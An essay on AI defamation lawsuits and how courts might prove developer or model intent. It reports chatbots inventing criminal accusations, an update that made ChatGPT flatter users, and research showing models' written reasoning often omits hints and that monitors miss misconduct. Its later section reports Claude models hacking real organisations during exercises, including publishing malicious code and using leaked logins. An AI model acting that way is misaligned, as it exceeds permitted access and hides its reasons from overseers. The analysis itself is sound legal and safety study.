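American libel law used to be close to strict liability, so a newspaper that printed a damaging falsehood could be held liable even if it had checked the story carefully. The Supreme Court changed that in 1964 in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued over a civil-rights advertisement that got some details wrong, and a jury had awarded him $500,000. The justices reasoned that people who argue about public affairs will inevitably make mistakes, and would keep quiet even about true things if any mistake could ruin them. The Court required public officials to prove actual malice, and it soon extended the rule to other public figures.

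Actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true, whatever the publisher feels about the person. A reporter who loathes a senator does not act with actual malice if he honestly believes the story. The Supreme Court held in 1968 that recklessness requires the publisher to have in fact doubted the story, so careless checking is not enough. The claimant must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require.

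Private people have less to prove than public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the Court let each state choose its own standard for them, as long as it required some fault, and most states chose negligence. Public figures have usually sought attention, and they can get the press to carry their reply. A plumber whom a newspaper falsely calls a thief has not sought attention and may have no way to reply. But if the falsehood touches a matter of public concern, even the plumber must prove actual malice to win punitive damages, or damages presumed without proof of loss.

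### The reader who did not believe it

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. Then he supplied a link instead. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open documents, but he kept trying and eventually got a summary in which Walters was supposedly the foundation's treasurer and was accused of embezzlement. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had a copy of the real complaint. Within an hour and a half he knew the accusation was false, and he never published it.

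Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for the company without a trial. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), gives her three grounds.

Cason's first ground was that the output did not defame Walters. In Georgia a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts. She decided that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings and had received fictional answers before, would not have believed the summary without checking it. Walters had objected that disclaimers should not count for so much. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes his brief, which called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on stories while adding that they may not be true.

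Cason also held that Walters had not shown fault. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice, but she found that he had not proved even negligence. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut the company's expert, who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. He argued that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would make things up. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for every error no matter how much care it took.

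Finally, Walters had admitted that the output did him no harm. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires first.

Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak for us to learn much from it. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by its industry's practices, because the company is so dominant that it more or less sets them. It will probably always meet that standard, while smaller developers may not.

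The most important part of the ruling for other public figures is what Cason said they must prove. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains that somebody at OpenAI had to be aware that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false, not just that ChatGPT might make a mistake.

Few claimants could show that without having complained first. If a chatbot answers a million questions a day about real people, and 1 per cent of the answers contain an invented fact, its developer can be practically certain of publishing about 10,000 false answers a day. But each answer has a 99 per cent chance of containing no invented fact, so nobody at the company has reason to doubt any particular one. On Cason's reading, the developer does not act with actual malice towards any of the 10,000 people it misdescribes.

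### Robby Starbuck's twenty-two statements

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, complained before he sued Google. The suit is still at an early stage, and the account below is based on unproven allegations in his court filing.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist and would produce arguments for his execution if a user asked. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee wrote to him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Starbuck complained on X again, and the employee told him that she had tried to help, failed and resigned. He then sent letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached Google's legal department.

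All 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine described sexual misconduct or accusations of it. Four placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The others included allegations that he had stalked an ex-wife who does not exist, falsely claimed to have served in the military, and pleaded guilty to shooting a man in the leg. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

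On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). To survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware, a claim only has to be possible, whereas federal courts require it to be plausible. Adams had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in his favour. She did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of the motion that it can.

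Adams first considered publication, which requires that someone other than the claimant receive the statement. Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received any of the 22 statements. Starbuck relied partly on a figure that Google's own AI had generated, which put the number of users who had received falsehoods about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that the rest of his complaint described the AI as making things up. Adams thought the AI might have counted its users and reported the number correctly, and he inferred that some of those users had received the statements in the suit.

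She also relied on two strangers who had approached Starbuck, one to ask about assault allegations and one who believed he had joined the riot. His lawyer conceded that finding the two could become a problem later. Delaware law does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement, so a reader's scepticism, like Riehl's, would not by itself defeat a claim there. Google's disclaimers might defeat one, but Adams had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them.

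### A confession from the software

Starbuck also says that Google's AI generated an admission that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and he offered this as evidence of actual malice. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it yet because, on the record she had, the system might have been able to examine its own design and might have accurately described a bias it found there.

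In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), the law professor Eugene Volokh dismisses such admissions as "red herrings". He seems right, because a language model generates text that fits the conversation. A confession fits suspicious questions about bias much as an invented conviction fits a request for a biography. Experiments have also found models unreliable at reporting on their own workings. Starbuck's argument requires the system to have described itself accurately despite having been wrong about him 22 times.

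Adams's decision makes sense as procedure, though. She had no evidence of what the system could do, and the rules did not let her guess in Google's favour. The case can now move to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. If Google's staff did build in a bias, their instructions, data choices and e-mails would show it far better than a chatbot transcript. If Starbuck finds no such evidence, the admission will help him very little.

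### What a complaint changes

The warnings Google received about the falsehoods are a much better argument for actual malice. Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy, says that the state of mind that counts is Google's, not the AI's, and that Google might have had actual malice if its executives and lawyers knew of the falsehoods and the company kept publishing them.

Complaints matter more for chatbots than for newspapers. An editor's state of mind counts on the day the story is published, usually before the subject complains. Each chatbot answer is a new publication. If Starbuck complains on Tuesday about Monday's answer and the chatbot repeats the error on Wednesday, the developer could then be publishing it knowingly, even though nobody chose it on Monday.

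Much depends on what the letters say. Adams had not seen them and assumed that they might have identified all 22 statements. If they mentioned the Capitol riot, the four later answers about it seem to count against Google. They may not have mentioned the shooting, which appears in Starbuck's list only in October. Even so, if most of the accusations that a system generates about a man are false, anyone who knows this has reason to think that a new one is probably false too. Walters could not show that kind of awareness, which could cover even a falsehood that nobody has yet seen.

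A denial by itself proves little, since guilty people also deny things, but invented accusations are unusually easy to check. Someone at Google could have looked for the article or court record that an answer cited, and Starbuck alleges that his accusers' sources were made up. Courts have treated fabrication by people as evidence of actual malice.

A claimant suing a company must also prove that the people responsible for the publication had the guilty state of mind. Google argued that notice to its lawyers was not notice to those people. Adams replied that managing an AI system is a team effort, and she was not convinced that the team excluded the legal department. If notice to lawyers did not count, a company could stay ignorant by keeping complaints away from its engineers.

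A company cannot correct a chatbot by deleting a sentence, as an editor can with a website, because the chatbot composes each answer afresh. To respond properly, it would have to reproduce the false answers or find them in its logs, then retrain the model, check new answers about that person against real sources, or block the subject. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained the remedy, but Adams found no rule that required him to do so at this stage. At trial, what Google could have done would matter a great deal. Engineers who tried a filter that failed would be hard to call reckless, but a company that confirmed the error and left the system alone would have chosen to do so, even though nobody chose the original falsehood.

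James Keene's suit against Google may test this more directly. Keene is a former FBI informant who helped gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, a story told in the television series *Black Bird*. In 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, stated that Keene himself was serving a life sentence. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), he alleges that he complained three times and that Google apologised each time. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he now also alleges that in June 2026 an Overview repeated, almost word for word, an answer he had already sued over. He too must prove actual malice, because the court treats him as a public figure on this subject.

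Judge Thomas Durkin let part of Keene's case go ahead in September 2026 and considered *Walters* very different. He reasoned that someone who types a name and "net worth" into Google is looking for facts and has been given no reason to doubt the answer.

German law generally allows a court to order a defendant to stop making a false statement without proof of fault, which suits a claimant who mainly wants the falsehood removed. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that Google's AI had linked several companies to a fraud scheme, and that a similar answer appeared again after they had sent a formal legal warning. In 2026, the court ordered Google to stop, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, and Google said it would appeal.

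### A solar company with cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, began losing contracts in late 2024. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had seen, through Google, a claim that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued the company. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive said the story was false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

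In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh considers Wolf River's suit considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company has evidence of real losses and does not appear to be a public figure. If it is not a public figure, it would ordinarily need to prove only negligence. Google may still argue for a higher standard. In a 1985 newspaper case, Minnesota's highest court required businesses suing the media over matters of legitimate public interest to prove actual malice, and a court would have to decide whether Google's summaries count as media.

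Even under negligence, Wolf River must offer evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, which Walters did not provide. It alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation, which helps its case. An expert could testify that a careful company would compare an accusation of wrongdoing with the cited page before displaying it, and that this check would have caught the error. The jury would not need to learn why the model produced the accusation or whether anyone at Google knew it was false.

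The case is not close to a jury trial. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, and in January 2026 a judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed a 30-day deadline.

### Whom the threat of a lawsuit silences

If a chatbot invented the same accusation against Wolf River and a senator, only the senator would clearly have to prove actual malice. The justification would be that fear of lawsuits can silence speakers, but Ayres and Balkin argue that software cannot be silenced this way.

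However, developers who fear lawsuits can make a chatbot so cautious that it withholds true stories from its readers. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day about misconduct by public officials, of which 950 are accurate and 50 contain invented claims. A nervous developer could block the subject, which would stop the 50 false answers but also withhold the 950 accurate ones. It could instead check each answer against its sources. If the check stopped 45 of the false answers and wrongly withheld 20 accurate ones, the public would be much better off than with the block.

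The liability standard affects which of these a developer prefers. Under strict liability it would still owe damages for the five falsehoods that got through, so blocking might look safer. Under negligence it could defend itself by showing that its check was reasonable. The worry about silencing speech is therefore a much stronger objection to strict liability than to negligence. *Sullivan* did reject negligence when public officials sue, but the justices were thinking of critics who could not afford to defend every statement, whereas a company that screens millions of answers can document its checks in advance.

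The companies have not always made the free-speech argument themselves. Many states let defendants file a special motion to dismiss lawsuits that threaten to silence them, and Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* asks why OpenAI did not file one against Walters, or Google against Wolf River.

AEI defends the *Walters* ruling by arguing that it rewards developers for warning users and reducing errors. The findings on negligence and on what a reasonable reader would believe do reward those efforts. The actual-malice requirement, as Cason read it, hardly rewards them, because a developer that had made no effort could also say that nobody at the company knew about the particular answer, and might even prefer not to look for errors.

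## Can anyone show why an AI system, or its developer, did what it did?

Robby Starbuck has to prove what people at Google knew, and other rules require claimants to prove what a developer wanted. Their evidence can come from the developer's staff and files, which courts are used to, or from the AI model, which is unfamiliar to them. Researchers have tested the evidence from models in some detail, and most of it is weaker than it looks.

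### What a developer's files can show

In discovery, a claimant can question an AI developer's staff under oath and ask for the instructions they wrote for the model, their reasons for choosing the training data, their test results and their messages.

A group of authors suing OpenAI over pirated books has tried most of these. Judge Sidney Stein (2026) explains in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that an employee downloaded the books in 2018 from Library Genesis, a piracy website. OpenAI made two datasets from them, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these datasets, and deleted them in mid-2022. The reason for the deletion matters because it might show that the company knew the copying was illegal, and wilful infringement carries much higher damages.

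The authors have learned a good deal. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages and e-mails about its training process, the deletion and its plans to collect more books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). An OpenAI lawyer testified about who took part in the decision to delete and when they made it. The company also recovered and produced versions of the datasets, though the authors think they are incomplete.

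OpenAI's reasons for deleting the datasets have been much harder to get. It first wrote that it had deleted them "due to their non-use", then tried to withdraw the statement and argued that any reasons it had were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to disclose its lawyers' messages as well, which she found "likely probative of willfulness" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). Stein set that order aside in February 2026. He held that a company keeps its privilege when it merely denies acting wilfully, but can lose it by arguing that its staff honestly thought they were acting lawfully. OpenAI has promised not to argue that, so a jury may never see some of the best evidence of its state of mind, though a judge has read it.

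### Behaviour that nobody decided on

Much of a model's behaviour doesn't come from anyone's decision, whereas downloading or deleting a file does. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

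A claimant who could read every document would probably not find an instruction to flatter, since OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery. The documents would still be useful. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in this model for a while, but no test before the launch measured it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version.

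If a user sued because the chatbot had encouraged him to stop taking his medication, he could not prove purpose and would struggle to prove knowledge. He could argue recklessness, but testers who dislike a model's tone haven't necessarily foreseen that it will hurt anyone. The same documents would support a negligence claim much better, because a jury could ask whether a careful company would have tested for a risk that its staff had already discussed.

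### A formula for intention

If no person intended a harm, one can still ask whether the model did. Computer scientists have tried to define what it means for a model to intend something. Whether a court should hold anyone responsible for a model's intention is a separate legal question.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that you intended an outcome if you would have acted differently had your action made no difference to it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a refined version with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would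 have lit the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway.

For a single outcome, the definition fits on one line. Call the action the agent took A, the alternative B and the outcome o, and let U stand for how well the agent expects to do by its own goals. The agent intended o if:

U(B) < U(A) ≤ U(B, with o guaranteed)

The agent preferred A, but B would have been at least as good if it had also been certain to bring about o.

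Suppose the firm with the recipe app had let an AI agent pick the voice and told it to maximise sign-ups. The agent picks voice A, which sounds like the radio presenter, because it expects 1,000 sign-ups from A and only 800 from voice B, which sounds like nobody famous. Whether it intended the confusion depends on how many sign-ups it would expect from B if listeners were certain to mistake B for the presenter too. If it would expect at least 1,000, say 1,010, A no longer has an advantage, and the agent intended the confusion. If it would expect only 820, because A's main attraction is that it is easier to understand, the confusion was a side effect.

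Even if the agent in that second case had been certain that listeners would be confused, the formula would still clear it, as it clears Bob over the car, because it covers only what the *Model Penal Code* calls purpose. A court therefore could not use the formula to apply a rule under which knowledge is enough.

The simple version also fails when an agent has several motives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and would plant it to kill either one alone. Removing his effect on either person would not change his choice, so he seems to have intended neither death. Both papers solve this by looking for the smallest group of outcomes that together account for the choice.

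The main difficulty is identifying the system's goal. An engineer can read the goal of a simple trading program in its code, but nobody can reliably read a language model's expectations and preferences, if it has any, from its billions of internal numbers. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses only behaviour. The tester runs the model, changes the situation so that the suspected outcome is already certain, and runs it again. If the model's behaviour changes, the outcome was part of the reason for the original behaviour. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana, and continued if the user had mentioned an apple.

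The test can go wrong because changing one fact in a prompt also means changing its wording. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably triggered the refusal by naming the explosive, but the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

A claimant would also need the same version of the model, all the input it had received, and permission to run it repeatedly with edits. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, so the man who stopped his medication could test it only if the company had kept a copy.

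### Do models give their real reasons?

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A lawyer might hope to use it as evidence of why a model did what it did.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how far such reasoning can be trusted. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. One of his hints was that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and another was that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276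 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the method. Young got 75 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that he counted acknowledgements more generously. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59 per cent for the same model, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's overall rate also rose from 70 to 83 per cent when he classified the same transcripts with a different automated method. Opposing experts in court could easily choose different methods and get different rates from the same transcripts.

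The user usually sees only the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87 per cent of the reasoning passages but only 29 per cent of the answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A claimant should therefore ask for the reasoning logs rather than rely on a screenshot of the answer.

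The logs have gaps too, especially when a model works with files and tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as conservative politics, and then asked for their views on questions such as whether a county should resettle refugees. The evidence came either in the user's message or through a tool that fetched, say, the user's e-mails. When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

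*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions instead of planted hints, which could be criticized as artificial, and still found reasoning that did not match how the models reached their answers. Models trained to reason did better than others. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the record is becoming less complete.

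These experiments show that a factor's presence in a model's stated reasoning is much more informative than its absence. If a hiring model's log refers to an applicant's age, that is a good reason to investigate whether age affected the result. If the log never refers to age, the employer still has very little evidence that age had no effect.

### Asking a model about itself

A claimant could also ask the model why it did something, as Starbuck did when Google's AI generated its "admission" of bias. Researchers test whether models can report on their own workings by creating cases where they already know the right answer. They insert a pattern that corresponds to a concept into the model's internal activity, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought.

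*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes tell when researchers have injected a thought into them and name the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, identified "all caps". It also described the injected thought as "overly intense", which the researchers suspect was an embellishment prompted by their question. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers told the model that they would inject a thought on only half the trials. Without the trials that had no injection, a model that always answered yes would score perfectly on detection.

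So models have some ability to report on themselves, but a court could not tell a genuine report from an embellished one. The researchers could check a report against the thought they had put into the model, but Starbuck's lawyers had no known reason to compare with the answer from Google's AI.

### How Anthropic investigated its own models

Anthropic had far better access than any claimant when it tried to explain harm caused by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The models were asked to hack fictional targets and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, found in August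 among records that the first search had missed.

It also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July the company had said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a package of malicious code on PyPI, a public library where Python programmers get most of their software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model kept describing all this as a simulation. The investigators showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and these copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. In the original reasoning,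 the model had clearly identified the systems as real for about 1 per cent of its actions.

The investigators then edited the record and reran the model from the middle. When they strengthened the signs that the system was real, just before the model committed to uploading the package, its reasoning mentioned that possibility in 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent. The rate at which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent, so its stated belief in a simulation does not seem to explain much of its conduct. But when they inserted an unambiguous notice that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route.

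Similar edits gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model went on accessing the company's systems in 69 per cent of reruns without evidence that the company was real, and in 67 per cent with it. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Whether access was permitted seems to have affected this model's behaviour far more than whether the company was real.

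Reruns also showed that a single record can mislead. A third model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, which looked like conscience. When the investigators replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into something people can read. One of them describes that activity in ordinary English. At 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, but at 44 of these the tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and the company treated this as weak evidence.

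The written reasoning could also mislead a reviewer. An automated monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it read the reasoning, and about half when the investigators gave it only the instructions, actions and results.

Even with all this access, Anthropic could not establish whether Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking real systems. The model's answers to follow-up questions changed with the wording, and it acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer was private (27 per cent compared with 13 per cent). The company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They also did not find a definitive cause in the model's training.

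Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour. A claimant could do more with this account than with any of the interpretability results, because it records what the staff knew, what they preferred and why.

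So far, the account is Anthropic's own. The company has agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation.

### What a court could use today

The developer's documents are the most reliable evidence of intent. They have dates and authors, and lawyers can question the authors. They can show that someone ordered the harm, or that staff knew of a risk and went ahead, even when nobody can explain the AI system's output.

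Rerunning the model gives the best evidence about it, provided that both sides can repeat the runs. The nurse with the low letting score could ask an expert to change the two hundred details on her form one at a time, which would take 200 runs and reveal any detail that matters by itself. If the score depends on pairs of details, a computer could still easily test all 19,900 pairs, but there are more than 1.3 million groups of three. The expert would also have to decide what to change each detail to. A good result would show the court what lowered her score, but not that anyone meant to lower it.

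The model's written reasoning is more useful for deciding what to test. If the log mentions that an applicant has moved house three times in two years, her lawyer can test that detail first. A court should give very little weight to a model's later explanation of its own conduct unless reruns support it. For now, interpretability results could at most support other evidence, since Anthropic did not treat its own results as decisive even for a model it had built.

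## Who should bear the burden of proof when the developer has no explanation?

When nobody can explain a harm from the developer's files or its model, the court must still decide the case, and the burden of proof determines who loses. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must persuade the court that each disputed fact is more likely true than not. If the judge finds two accounts equally believable, the claimant loses.

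A legislature can change that result without changing the standard. For instance, it could still hold firms liable only for deliberate imitation but require the recipe firm to prove that it did not deliberately imitate. Lawmakers and judges also have several milder options.

### Keeping records and handing them over

The mildest tool is a duty to keep records. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to build in automatic logs and to document their key design choices and the reasons for them. A similar duty would have forced the recipe firm to record why its team liked that voice. But a cooking app is not high-risk, and the EU has delayed a core part of the Act, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

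Records help claimants only if they can see them. American claimants can demand a company's internal files, but German courts have traditionally given claimants much less access. When Germany drafted new disclosure rules for product cases, its chambers of commerce objected in DIHK's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) that the rules contradicted basic principles of German civil procedure and that companies would have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions. This documentation would be a real burden, but it would also give claimants more records to request.

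European claimants may be able to get messages with company lawyers that American claimants cannot. In the United States, writers suing OpenAI over pirated books could not get its lawyers' messages about why it deleted the datasets. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Reed Smith, warns companies that many EU countries do not treat messages with in-house lawyers as privileged.

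No order can produce a note that nobody wrote, however, and the recipe firm could comply in full by handing over an empty folder.

### When records disappear

In 1722 a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a London goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The boy sued. Since nobody could value stones that the goldsmith would not produce, the Chief Justice told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Lawyers call this an adverse inference.

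Under a 2015 rule, a judge in an American federal court can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. If the company was merely careless, the judge can only repair the damage, for example by letting the claimant tell the jury about the loss. To get the instruction, a claimant who lacks evidence that a developer intended harm must therefore prove that the developer meant to deprive them of the records.

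OpenAI deleted the datasets the year before the first authors sued. The authors would have to show that OpenAI should already have expected a lawsuit and that it deleted the data to keep them from using it as evidence, which would be difficult. Judges have more freedom when a company still has its records and defies an order to produce them, because they can treat the disputed fact as proved.

The presenter could use neither power. The recipe firm did not destroy or withhold anything.

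### Accidents that speak for themselves

In the English case of *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. Witnesses saw the barrel fall but could not say why. The judges reasoned that barrels do not fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so the owner had to explain himself. This doctrine is called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It generally applies when an accident would not ordinarily happen without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

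The Supreme Court of California stretched the doctrine in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra had woken from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, so the court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain the injury. At the trial that followed, the judge ruled against the defendants even though those who testified said they had seen nothing that could have caused it.

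People harmed by AI are often in Ybarra's position: the company controls the system, and the injured person knows nothing about what happened inside it. The other condition is harder to meet, because chatbots invent facts even when their developers take care. Mark Walters lost partly for this reason, since he could not show that a careful company would have avoided the error. The doctrine fits better when a company has confirmed that a chatbot invented a private person's criminal conviction and the chatbot then repeats it. A jury might reasonably think that a careful company would have prevented the repetition.

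### The EU's presumptions

A rebuttable presumption is stronger, because the court takes a fact as true until the other side disproves it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, applies several such presumptions to AI developers. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, before a May 2026 correction). An older product can come under the new rules if a software update or its own continued learning changes it substantially.

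Liability under the directive is strict, and software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. A developer cannot avoid liability by saying that nobody expected the system's behaviour. Under the recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of the text, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" is liable for harm the product causes. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, so disclaimers like those that helped OpenAI against Walters would protect a developer much less.

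The injured person must still prove the damage, a defect, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Suppose a smart heating controller learns a family's habits. While they are away one January night, it turns off the boiler, the pipes freeze, and water ruins the floor.

If the family asks for evidence and shows that their claim is plausible, the court must require the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents from its existing data, and the judge can require the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The judge can also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read the files.

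Article 10 lists four situations in which the court must presume a defect:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The family shows that the controller broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Leaving out a logging function that the law requires also counts.
- The family shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
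- Despite the disclosure, the family faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect, in particular because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely.

If the controller is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. It can presume causation when proving it would be excessively difficult, if the family shows that a causal link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions, for example by proving that a power cut had stopped the boiler.

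The provision on excessive difficulties matters most for opaque models. The family has to argue that proof would be too hard, but does not have to prove this difficulty or explain how the AI works.

The presumption helps most in countries where the usual standard of proof is highest. German judges normally require something close to practical certainty before they treat a fact as proved, while Irish judges ask only whether it is more likely than not. If the evidence persuaded a judge that there was a 65 per cent chance of a defect, the family would lose in Germany and win in Ireland without the presumption. With it, they would probably win in both countries unless the company could rebut it, assuming that "likely" means more likely than not.

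The company also has defences, and can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. Showing that nobody can see inside the model may not be enough, because a defect that nobody can explain may still be easy to find. A company that tested its controller in simulated frosts could notice that the controller sometimes switched off the boiler, even if the engineers never learned why.

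### Why a copied voice or a libel falls outside

Under the directive, people can claim only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Only human beings can be injured persons, so Wolf River Electric could not claim for its cancelled contracts.

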